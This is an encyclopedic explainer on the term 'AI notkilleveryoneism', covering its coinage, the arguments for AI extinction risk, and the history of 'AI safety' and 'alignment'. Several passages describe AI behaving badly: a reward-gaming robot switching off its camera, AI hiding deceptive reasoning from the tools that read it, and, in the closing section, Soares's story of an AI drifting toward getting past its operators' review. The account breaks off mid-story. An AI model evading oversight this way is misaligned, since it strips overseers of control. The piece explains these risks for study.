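# "AI notkilleveryoneism": a deliberately ugly name for preventing human extinction by AI

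## What does "AI notkilleveryoneism" mean?

AI notkilleveryoneism is a half-joking name for the effort to ensure that advanced artificial intelligence does not kill all humans. A copy of the term's Wiktionary entry on legost.in credits the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with coining it in 2023. It caught on mostly among people who already took the danger seriously, many of them on LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded. They felt the older names, "AI safety" and "AI alignment", had stretched to cover much milder problems.

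Wiktionary defines the word as "AI safety", adding in brackets that the harms to prevent include literal human extinction. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), a post on MIRI's blog, he wrote "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)". Both explanations use terms that the new word was supposed to replace. They also differ on what the word covers, as one of the cases below will show.

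### The parts of the word

The term joins the simple words "not", "kill" and "everyone" without spaces or hyphens, so a reader has to stop to separate them. It then adds "-ism", a suffix that normally turns a noun or an adjective into the name of a doctrine, as in "federalism" or "pacifism". Here the suffix follows a whole predicate, and the result sounds like the name of an academic school of thought.

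Doctrines also have opponents, and most of the joke comes from this. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Response to nostalgebraist*, asked who on earth "would want to be a not-notkilleveryoneist". The word makes a wish that practically everyone shares sound like the creed of a faction, and jokingly implies that in AI development somebody has to argue for it.

The term has several spellings, all with the same meaning. Some people write "notkilleverybodyism" or "NotKillEveryoneism". Others write "AIdontkilleveryoneism", which joins "AI" to the rest of the word and reads like an instruction to the machine. Worley (2023) capitalizes only the "N" of the second word in the title *AI Notkilleveryoneism*.

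Nostalgebraist complained that "notkilleveryoneism" borrows ordinary language without its ordinary meaning, since everyone now alive will die within a century or so, with or without AI. Byrnes, who sometimes calls himself a "doomer" (an often hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction), replied that people like him have two separate objections to AI killing all humans. They expect the AIs to go on to build a bad long-term future, and they are also human beings, some with children, who do not want AIs to murder them. He thinks the word appeals to the second objection and sees nothing wrong with that, because an ordinary person can object to being murdered without having a considered opinion about the distant future. On this reading, the word refers to people being killed, so it is irrelevant that everyone will die eventually.

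Taken literally, "notkilleveryoneism" means only that an AI should leave somebody alive. An AI could meet that condition while still killing a horrifying number of people, since "not killing everyone" is different from "killing no one". The literal reading is very close to a standard that Yudkowsky had seriously set out the year before.

### The worry behind it

The killer that people who use the word have in mind is a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Why would such a thing kill anyone? Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who reject the conclusion, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. They treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the nearest thing to a canonical case. The details do vary from writer to writer, but a short version is easy to give, and MIRI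 puts one at the head of its revised edition of Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which first appeared in June 2022. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's or broader.)

The argument begins with the claim that intelligence can serve any goal. A system may be very good at working out how to get what it wants and still want something that people would find pointless or appalling. Nobody knows how to reliably give a smarter-than-human system the right goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues more cautiously that, without substantial effort to prevent it, AGIs could learn goals that conflict with human interests. Finally, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. MIRI's example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI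 that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears humans no ill will, but their bodies contain atoms it could use to make paperclips.

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, explains that last step for an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He argues that it would harvest the living world as well as the sun, so long as the living world yields more energy than collecting it takes. The Earth holds little energy compared with the rest of the universe, but the AI can use both. And if it encloses the sun to capture the light, everyone on Earth freezes, even if the AI never touches them. It would also have a separate motive to kill people, he adds, because a species that has just built one superintelligence might build a second, which could be a serious rival. Soares is explicit that all of this applies only to an AI that does not care about humans at all. Whether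 a real one might care slightly, and how that would change the odds of everyone dying, is a long-running dispute.

Four older terms come up constantly in discussions of this worry.

- **AI safety** is work on preventing harm from AI. Some people use it for extinction risk alone and others for every kind of harm. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes a PhD thesis from 2021 according to which "AI safety" had, until recently, been the commonest name for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI.
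- **AI alignment** is getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers, or humanity, intend. AI companies also use the word for training chatbots to behave as wanted.
- **Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity's future could have been. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* suspects that most people hear only the extinction half.
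- **AI takeover** means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone survives.

AI notkilleveryoneism is narrower than existential risk from AI, because humanity could lose its future without anyone being killed. Some people drawn to the word have always had these larger stakes in mind. In May 2023, Worley was glad that talk of AI killing everyone had become acceptable, but said it still felt weird to discuss stakes higher than "merely killing all humans".

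### How low the bar is

Near the start of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says all he wants is justified belief that an AI powerful enough to matter "will not kill literally everyone". He does not care what method produces that belief. "If there are any survivors," he writes, "you solved alignment." He is correcting readers who thought he was demanding much more, such as a mathematical proof of safety or a machine with exactly the values of humankind, and that he was gloomy because nobody could deliver it.

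He also put numbers on it, saying he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That risk would be unacceptable in any other branch of engineering; no regulator would license a power station with even a millionth of it. Yudkowsky's point was that, with the techniques available, developers were not on course to do even this well.

The two formulations do not quite match. An AI that was certain to kill seven billion of the roughly eight billion people alive and spare the rest would pass the first test, because it would leave survivors, but clearly fail the second. Yudkowsky could be casual about the difference because he also believed that practically all the difficulty lies in getting from certain extinction to anything better. Once developers had managed that, he thought, slightly more effort would probably bring the risk below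 five percent. This is somewhat plausible, since people who can make a method work half the time presumably understand the problem well enough to improve on it. But it is a guess about where the difficulty lies, and someone who expects progress to come in even steps has no reason to treat "a few survivors" as close to "nearly everyone survives".

The standard is lenient only about how many people die. The AI must also be able to do something very large, so a system that is harmless because it is weak does not count. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is safe but does nothing to stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. He wanted an AI that could carry out a single task big enough to prevent anyone else from building a lethal one. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, though he said he did not advocate this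 and meant it as a rough measure of the power required.

That requirement is much of the reason someone could set the bar so low and still expect failure. An AI capable of the task could also kill everyone if its makers got its goals wrong, and then there would be no second attempt. Yudkowsky thought the problem was solvable in principle. He supposed that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. But they don't have that textbook, and they can't write it by trial and error.

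"Alignment" means something different in more academic writing. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, counts an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which might be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This standard is very demanding when the entity is humanity. An AI that completed the one big task its makers gave it, settled ten thousand people on an island with adequate food, and took the rest of the planet for its own purposes would pass the survivors test, but nobody would say that it shared human values.

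An AI aligned with a single person could still kill everyone, if that person wanted everyone dead. AI notkilleveryoneism aims to prevent exactly that, so the term is not simply a weaker form of "alignment", even though Soares used the two as synonyms.

People can set the bar at survival and still want much more. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said he was mostly focused on making the future of the physical universe wonderful. He and Yudkowsky think survival is the part of this that people are about to get wrong.

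### Four cases

Many chatbot makers would class a chatbot that insults its users as a problem of AI safety or AI alignment. It falls outside AI notkilleveryoneism because it doesn't kill anyone, and the term is meant in large part to exclude such problems.

The word "everyone" in "AI notkilleveryoneism" excludes self-driving car crashes, which kill a few people at a time. Even ten thousand crashes would fall outside the term, though the exclusion isn't a judgment about how much they matter. The older term "AI safety" has a strong claim to cover them. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes an interview in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked what AI safety could possibly be if it didn't include keeping AI-driven cars from crashing. He thought that "safety" ordinarily refers to acute risks, where something happens at a particular place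 and time and one tries to stop it, and that people who wanted to talk about risks to whole societies needed to move beyond the word.

The third case, in which a person uses an AI to design a virus and starts a pandemic, is harder. If the virus kills a hundred million people, the word "everyone" again excludes it, but if it could kill all humans, the answer is less clear. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, describes the standard worry about superhuman AI as including destruction through misuse as well as through misalignment, and Wiktionary's explanation, which refers to AI "causing" extinction, seems broad enough to include a virus that an AI designed. Soares's gloss, which equates notkilleveryoneism with alignment, suggests that the case doesn't count, because the AI did what its user wanted and the failure was in giving that user access to it. The word leaves unclear whether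 it covers extinction caused by people using AI, so it wouldn't help someone decide whether to fund work on, say, screening orders for synthetic DNA.

In the fourth case, AI systems seize control of the world and some people survive. Read literally, the word does not apply, because the AI did not kill everyone. A sentence in *AGI Ruin*, also read literally, would even count this outcome as alignment solved. That is an odd description of an AI takeover, and Yudkowsky probably did not have one in mind, since the sentence comes in a passage about an AI that carries out a task for its makers. Under the definition of existential risk, the outcome is an existential catastrophe if the survivors have permanently lost most of what their future could have been.

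When critics pressed Soares on this in the same discussion, he agreed that "humanity will die" would be the wrong phrase for a future in which people live on, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, though he thought such a future unlikely. But he would still say that an AI had killed us if it was slightly fond of something like humans, built an improved imitation of humanity, and kept that instead. He also found it plausible that an AI would record people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Whether the people in those recordings count as survivors depends on what one thinks a person is, and the term "notkilleveryoneism" doesn't specify that.

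## Why did some researchers think "AI safety" and "AI alignment" had lost their meaning?

Researchers who worry about extinction called their field "AI safety" until that phrase also covered self-driving cars. Many of them then switched to "AI alignment", but within a few years AI companies were using that term for training chatbots to follow instructions. People who objected had two complaints, which they didn't always distinguish. One was dilution, which happens when a term becomes too broad to identify what it was coined for. The other was co-option, which happens when an organization adopts a movement's term for its own, different purposes.

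The fullest account of both changes is a pair of 2026 posts, one on each word, by David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute. He has long belonged to the community he describes, and some other members remember the history differently.

### "AI safety" and self-driving cars

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger dates the first change to around 2015. He says people whose real concern was AI destroying the world adopted the name "AI safety" to make that concern respectable, because the name also covered ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

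His example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and five colleagues. They illustrated their problems with a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its goal covers only dirt, or switch off its own camera if its reward depends on seeing no mess. Amodei and his colleagues thought they could discuss such accidents well without extreme scenarios. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda and quote its description of the subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may come from poorly designed real-world systems.

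This description covered both an AI that killed everyone because of a design flaw and the robot that broke the vase. Researchers could run experiments on the robot, so someone could now spend a whole career in AI safety without having an opinion about extinction.

Krueger thinks the strategy partly succeeded. When he joined the British institute, his fellow research director, Yarin Gal, used the label "AI safety" for himself but not "AI existential safety" (sometimes "AI x-safety"), which means work aimed only at existential risk from AI. Krueger and Andrew Critch had put "existential safety" in the title of a long paper in 2020, and *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, written that October, praised Critch for separating it from safety in general. According to Krueger, people popularized the longer phrase to fight the dilution that had looked useful a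 few years earlier.

Others tried to split "safety" into "short-term safety" and "long-term safety". Krueger disliked this too, because "short-term safety" grouped research on fairness and transparency with almost unrelated research on car crashes, and "long-term" implied that extinction was a long way off.

By March 2024, the breadth of the term "AI safety" had made the news. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) reported that the new US AI Safety Institute had a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Yudkowsky told him that stopping AIs from killing everyone and getting banks' AIs to make fair loans were different projects and needed different names. Yudkowsky also said that most people who worked on AI bias were scornful of extinction risk, and he suspected them of broadening every term for work on preventing extinction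 in order to stop that work.

Krueger's history makes this hard to accept as the whole story, since on his account the people worried about extinction began the broadening themselves.

### "AI alignment" and InstructGPT

*Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a question posted on LessWrong, describes people choosing "AI alignment" because "AI safety" had come to include wider ethical and security concerns. The person asking had seen this preference only among people from the LessWrong community who worked on existential risk, and wondered whether anyone else shared it. In his 2021 PhD thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had become the more popular term and was more specific to existential safety.

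Yudkowsky had another reason for liking it. On Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas, he complained that "safety" made good outcomes sound like an optional extra. Engineers don't have a theory of "bridge safety" separate from the theory of building bridges that stay up. He also thought an older name, the "control problem", sounded as if the AI were already headed in a bad direction and somebody had to wrestle with it.

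At that time most AI researchers ignored the problem or thought it silly to talk about a machine's goals. Krueger's second post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, credits GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, with changing their minds. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it didn't follow instructions. It could translate "apple" into French, but the user had to write the request as text to complete, such as a list of fruits with their French names that ended with "apple" and a blank. GPT-3 would then fill in "pomme" as the most likely continuation.

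OpenAI introduced InstructGPT as a remedy in early 2022. Contractors wrote good answers to a collection of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the first model by trial and error to produce answers that the second model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that it is useful because people find it easier to judge a good answer than to write one.

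The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model probably didn't know more, but it was better at doing what people asked. This is fairly good evidence that getting a model to do something is a separate problem from making it able to do it.

OpenAI announced InstructGPT as "aligning" language models to follow instructions. There is a reasonable case for the word, but Yudkowsky had worried about a different problem, which was how to give a superintelligence the right goals when a mistake would leave nobody to correct it. If InstructGPT misunderstood a request, the user got a bad answer and tried again. Its training also relied on contractors to tell good answers from bad ones, which they may be unable to do when a system is much smarter than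 they are or is deceiving them. Once both problems were called "alignment", a company could report progress on alignment whenever its product became more obedient.

According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, researchers soon used "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want, when it had meant getting them to *want* to do what we want. The two meanings differ because a model that wants to do a task may still fail if it doesn't know how. "Alignment" and "safety" also swapped reputations. Krueger recalls a researcher telling him recently, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff," and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

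### Soares and the treadmill

On October 7, 2022, almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nate Soares wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022) that he preferred "alignment" to "safety", but that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and he might need a new word soon. On such a treadmill, people choose a new word to escape what the old one has come to mean, but the new word's meaning drifts too, and they have to choose again.

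Most of the post is about a different problem with "safety", that it suggests too small an ambition. Soares found that people took it to mean that humanity wins if someone builds a harmless but useless AI, or that nobody should ever take a risk. He worried that researchers would replace the hard problem of building an AI that is both safe and powerful enough to matter with the much easier one of building a weak system and arguing that it counted as an AGI. Safety was only a stand-in for his real goal, a wonderful long-term future, which he thought would eventually require humanity to build superintelligences. He said people should drop the label if it made them forget this.

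Some readers doubted that the stand-in and the goal differed much in practice. One struggled to think of a case where they conflicted, and eventually suggested permanent surveillance to stop anyone from developing advanced AI. Another suggested economic stagnation, which would also prevent disaster but do terrible harm.

A third commenter thought Soares had misjudged his audience, since hardly anyone was building useless AIs for the sake of safety. If ordinary AI researchers were told to aim for near-optimal long-term outcomes, each would think this described what they were already doing, whether that was racing toward a technological utopia or stopping a model from mislabeling photographs in racist ways. The word "safety" at least brought to mind AI systems behaving badly and causing harm, and one could then explain extinction as an extreme hazard. The commenter said "alignment" was already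 broken as a term, citing InstructGPT, which OpenAI had billed as alignment. Perhaps it was, but it didn't seem to do anything about existential risk.

This commenter was probably right that a name won't direct attention if everyone can apply it to their own work. But the exchange also shows that Soares had two conflicting aims for a word. He wanted it to exclude minor problems and to point toward a magnificent future. AI notkilleveryoneism, which he was using by 2023, excludes minor problems much better than "alignment" did. By the standard of his 2022 post, though, it has the same fault as "safety", because it names only something to avoid.

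### Is alignment the same as existential safety?

In a short note published in 2023, Krueger criticized others who worried about human extinction for using "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" interchangeably. He wrote that this was making them reason badly.

Krueger had found three uses of "alignment". Some people meant getting AI systems to do what we want, which he thought was too broad because it describes most AI research. Some meant getting AI systems to *try* to do what we want, often called "intent alignment", and he wanted to reserve the word for this. Others used it as a new label for the whole community trying to prevent human extinction by AI. He objected that this use made alignment sound like the only way to prevent extinction.

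He gave several reasons to think it isn't. A moderate improvement in alignment might mainly make AI more useful, and so increase demand for it. Even perfect alignment might not be enough. He wrote that if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, the world might end by noon, even though nobody's goals had changed. Governments could lower the risk by coordinating, without any technical advance. Some technical work, such as methods for checking whether an AI shares its makers' values, would also help without aligning anything.

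He returned to that kind of checking in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, where he calls it the assurance problem and suspects that it may be much harder than alignment. Developers don't write an AI's goals into it. They train it by trial and error, and afterwards it is hard to tell what goals it has learned. So when a company says that its model is aligned, Krueger argues, it means only that the model's developers think it is. The company may also be talking about a tool that follows an instruction and then waits for the next one. It is much harder to make an agent whose values are so close to one's own that one could safely trust it with complete control. Even if developers manage that, somebody has to decide whose values the agent gets, and a company that pursues profit might well choose its own.

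Krueger points out that all of these confusions make the situation look better than it is. This is the strongest part of the complaint about "alignment" because it doesn't depend on who used the word first. For example, a politician who hears that alignment is going well may reasonably conclude that AI has become less likely to kill everyone, when the speaker meant that a chatbot now refuses fewer harmless requests.

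### Did "alignment" ever have one meaning?

Paul Christiano, who co-authored "Concrete Problems" and helped develop the training method behind InstructGPT, disputes the claim that companies corrupted a word that once had a clear meaning. In the LessWrong thread *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, he replied that "alignment" had never meant that, and he went through the history of the term.

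He first met the word in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who used "value alignment" to mean, roughly, matching an AI's goals to humanity's values. MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano himself used to say "AI control". He switched to "alignment" in 2017 because MIRI and Rob Bensinger, who worked there, suggested it as a synonym for the control problem in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the problem of getting an AI to act for the people who built it. All of these meanings are broader than keeping AI from killing everyone.

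Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital was the broadest. It used "AI alignment" to mean the whole study of how to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. Christiano thinks this is a terrible definition because almost anything might count. Commenting on Krueger's note, he said it would include AI ethics, as well as research that simply made AI more capable, if that turned out better for the world. It would even include making an AI better at politics so that it didn't start a war by accident. He said people who defined the word that broadly could hardly complain when others used it loosely.

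Another commenter under the note drew the opposite conclusion from the same Arbital page. This person argued that Yudkowsky's broad sense had come first and that Christiano had caused the confusion by narrowing an established word, so everyone should return to the original meaning. Christiano had thought his own usage predated the page, but he checked and conceded that the page was older. He still denied that one broad definition amounted to an agreed meaning. He noted that Yudkowsky had used the narrow sense in a 2016 talk, which introduced alignment with a robot whose goals differ from ours and the question of how to fix those goals so that they stay fixed.

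The disagreement persisted. *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes splitting "alignment" into "aimability", which is getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", which is choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes.

Christiano seems to be right about the history. The person he was answering in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* dropped the claim that "alignment" had ever referred only to existential risk, and made two weaker ones. The first was that people on LessWrong had usually been thinking about existential risk when they discussed alignment, and that Bostrom's chapter was plainly about it too. The second was that some of what OpenAI called alignment, such as getting GPT to understand and follow instructions, was really capability. Christiano replied that if "the control problem" applied only to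 superintelligence, nobody could be working on it today. He would classify teaching a model to understand instructions as capability, and training it to follow instructions it already understands as alignment. By this test, InstructGPT is mostly alignment if Krueger is right that GPT-3 could already do the tasks.

So the charge of co-option is weak, because OpenAI used the word in a sense that one of the field's best-known researchers had been defending for years. The charge of dilution is easier to defend, though the definition changed less than the kind of system people had in mind. MIRI and Bostrom were writing about systems smarter than any human, which readers could take for granted in 2015 but not by 2022.

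### The case for a broad "AI safety"

Some scholars think the broad sense of "AI safety" is correct, or at least preferable. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that AI safety had always covered a mix of issues. In her account, academics and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams laid the foundations, and the British government's institute then tried to narrow the term to technical problems with future systems.

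Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want the broad sense, but they don't support her account of the history. They say the idea that AI safety is about catastrophe is as old as the phrase. They argue that people *ought* to count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That includes bias, privacy and misinformation as well as extinction.

They judge a concept by whether it explains what unites the field and whether it helps to reduce harm. On the first criterion, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and would be much the same whatever danger the researcher had in mind. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. A definition restricted to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude much of this research.

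On the latter, they compare imagined research communities. One funds whatever will reduce harm most and listens to anyone who knows how to reduce it. Another considers only catastrophes from future systems. They argue that the restricted community should do worse because it will sometimes pass over the better project. They also fear that a company could use talk of distant catastrophes to resist regulation now. Extinction might get less attention in the broad community, but they reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. They say it would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect that it wouldn't.

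They say their argument applies to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk alone, whatever its name, so it applies to AI notkilleveryoneism. The argument assumes that the broad community can judge merit well. But they also observe that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Funders who compare projects on merit will tend to favor those whose merit they can measure. Work on extinction could then lose funding without anyone having decided that it mattered less, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares feared.

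Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics, reverse this complaint by treating existential risk as one of the things that *stretched* the word "safety". They start from safety engineering, the discipline behind the international standards for cars and industrial equipment, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers have mostly taken this to mean direct and physical harm. The paper borrows a term from psychology, "concept creep", for the way a word for harm spreads down to milder cases and sideways to new kinds of case. They argue that AI safety has spread down to users' emotional wellbeing and sideways to systemic injustice and existential risk. They take no position on whether this is good or bad overall.

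Engineers have always counted deaths, so an AI killing all humans is a harm in the most traditional sense, and an engineer would have more trouble fitting in algorithmic bias. Fearnley and Habli explain that existential risk also covers the loss of human autonomy and of humanity's capacity to create value and meaning. Those harms are newer to engineering, but "AI notkilleveryoneism" doesn't refer to them. Much of the quarrel over who stretched which term depends on the earlier meaning you start from. Lost human potential is the newer topic if you start from the engineers' old word "safety", but if you start from what early users meant by "AI safety", the newer topic is self-driving cars.

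### "AI security" and "Super Intelligence"

The broad sense of "safety" made the term easier to attack politically. In 2024 an attendee of a White House advisory committee meeting told Albergotti of a worry that AI safety would become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". Krueger writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that this happened. He says the Trump administration and technology interests tied the phrase to wokeness and used the association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. This was easier because early safety work on language models had made reducing racial and gender bias a major goal.

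Some organizations responded by switching to the term "AI security". The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. President Biden's main order on AI was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". The order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 is called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's order tells agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled risks and presents AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

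"Security" doesn't cover biased loan decisions, which Yudkowsky may prefer. But the word normally implies an attacker, so it fits a hacker or terrorist using AI better than an AI that nobody is directing. Krueger says people are again using "AI safety" as shorthand for AI existential safety, though it still covers much else. He thinks the confusion over that term has done less damage than the confusion over "alignment".

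Until 2026, "superintelligence" had kept its meaning better than either name, and it was still the usual word for the hypothetical AI that might kill everyone. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being.

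The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, offers schoolchildren "SI literacy" and a "Presidential SI Challenge". It also applies the name to earlier policies, so a July 2025 plan to export American chips and models is now about "the American SI Stack".

Trump's reasons were unrelated to extinction. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that he said "It's not artificial, it's super" in early December, but added that it might sometimes be too super and that people had to be a little careful. Some agencies were still saying "AI". The order makes it harder to warn the government about superintelligence, because officials who follow it will use nearly the same word for ordinary software such as a spam filter. The White House writes the term as two words, which might have helped to keep the meanings apart,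 but both Dickey and Giella spell it as one.

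## Who coined the word, and who has used it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky almost certainly coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", probably between October 2022 and March 2023. Wiktionary's entry gives only the year 2023, and other accounts that credit him don't give a date. Most of the early examples come from LessWrong and closely related sites, including two from the same argument about OpenAI.

### When did it first appear?

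In October 2022, Soares wrote that he might soon need a replacement for "alignment". If Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI, had already been promoting one, Soares would probably have known. Soares was using "notkilleveryoneism" by March 21, 2023, when MIRI (2023) published his post *Deep Deceptiveness* on its website. He explained the word only by putting "alignment" in brackets after it, which he evidently thought was enough for his readers.

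Paul Christiano also used the word early on, in a comment in the thread *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, where he argued that "alignment" had never meant that. He said he was sympathetic to "the recent amusing proposal" of AI notkilleveryoneism. He probably wrote this in early 2023, since he had switched to "alignment" in 2017 and said he had tried to use it consistently for six years. The comment also appeared in the discussion of a post that answered *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which Rob Bensinger and Yudkowsky had published by early December 2022. If Christiano was writing in January or February, the "recent" proposal could easily date from the end of 2022, and Wiktionary would be slightly wrong about the year.

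Part of the challenge was to explain where plans like OpenAI's alignment research plan would fail. One person responded with *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, which judges the plan by a management checklist that says goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The post complains that OpenAI described its goals in five words, "Value aligned" and "Follow human intent", and that nobody has defined these words in enough detail. Christiano's comment appears below this post, and Soares offered *Deep Deceptiveness* as part of his answer to the challenge. Both men therefore used the new word while arguing about a company's idea of alignment, though Christiano thought the company was using "alignment" reasonably.

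### Why did Yudkowsky want a new word?

Yudkowsky's writing explains the idea behind the word better than it explains why he chose it. At the end of March 2023 he published *Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all down* in *Time* magazine, in response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that asked AI developers to pause for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too short. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for artificial intelligence to current systems, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. By "safe" he meant "not killing literally everyone", rather than perfectly safe.

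The phrase in *Time* is almost the coined word written with spaces. Yudkowsky didn't use the word there, although Soares had used it eight days earlier. *Time*'s readers wouldn't have known it, and he could make the same point by saying what he meant by "safety". This suggests he intended the word mainly for people already tired of the older names.

In a LessWrong discussion, somebody quoted Yudkowsky as complaining that "AI safety" now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". Another person replied that he was wrong, because the usual name for those topics was "AI ethics". The reply is partly right. AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* lists biased algorithms and the poor treatment of workers who help train AI under "AI ethics". But it also says that "AI safety" can include harmful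 text from language models, which overlaps with the topics Yudkowsky disliked.

In that remark, Yudkowsky blamed academics and their funders rather than AI companies. This fits his later remarks to Albergotti about AI bias researchers.

Others have described Yudkowsky's motives more directly, but they don't quite agree. Ben Landau-Taylor, in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, says that outsiders had co-opted "AI safety" and then "AI alignment", and that Yudkowsky wanted a name they couldn't co-opt. Landau-Taylor thinks the attempt failed. AISafety.info says that Yudkowsky and others used the word "facetiously", because they felt the other terms tend to drift toward smaller risks.

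There is better early evidence for dilution. Immediately after welcoming the "recent amusing proposal", Christiano said that he found "Eliezer's complaints about linguistic drift very unsympathetic", so Yudkowsky was complaining about drift when the word was new. Yudkowsky may also have designed the word to be impossible to co-opt. Its ugliness makes this plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from what others said later.

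It is also unclear how serious Yudkowsky was. One LessWrong commenter wrote that he had "led a campaign" to replace the older names, which doesn't sound facetious. Both descriptions could be accurate, since he could have been joking about the new name but serious about dropping the old ones.

AISafety.info illustrates the drift with a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of "the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. This is a strange example of a term drifting, because Altman had written about the end of humanity in ordinary English. A new name for the field wouldn't have prevented the misunderstanding.

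### *Deep Deceptiveness*

Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, used the word to introduce a technical argument. He had been talking to alignment researchers at large AI companies, and some of them seemed to think that simply training an AI not to deceive people had a decent chance of working. He thought they were overlooking a problem, and he couldn't find any mention of it in the published plans of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic either.

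Two difficulties with the proposal were already well known. Developers who can't read an AI's internal reasoning can only train it against deception that shows up in its output. If they can read the reasoning and train against the deceptive thoughts they find, the AI may learn to have ones that their tools don't detect. Soares accepted that both were real obstacles but thought there was a deeper one, which he explained with a made-up story.

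In the story, an AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends lists of experiments to a laboratory where humans carry them out. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that it automatically drops any thought that leads in that direction. The AI notices that longer lists cause longer delays, which happen because the human operators are reading the lists and deciding whether to reject them. The AI doesn't know this because its developers, following earlier research on building systems that don't resist interruption, have kept it from remembering any rejections. It sees only that the delays are growing faster and faster, and it calculates that its next list, the longest so far, has a more than one percent chance of locking up the laboratory for two hundred years.

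The AI can't consider how to avoid the operators' review, because it would drop that thought at once. But it can look for the kinds of instruction that cause delays, as any engineer might. It finds that unfamiliar instructions take longer and that the delays depend on the kinds of questions the operators are asking that day. Its reasoning then begins to stall, because its next thoughts are too close to deception.

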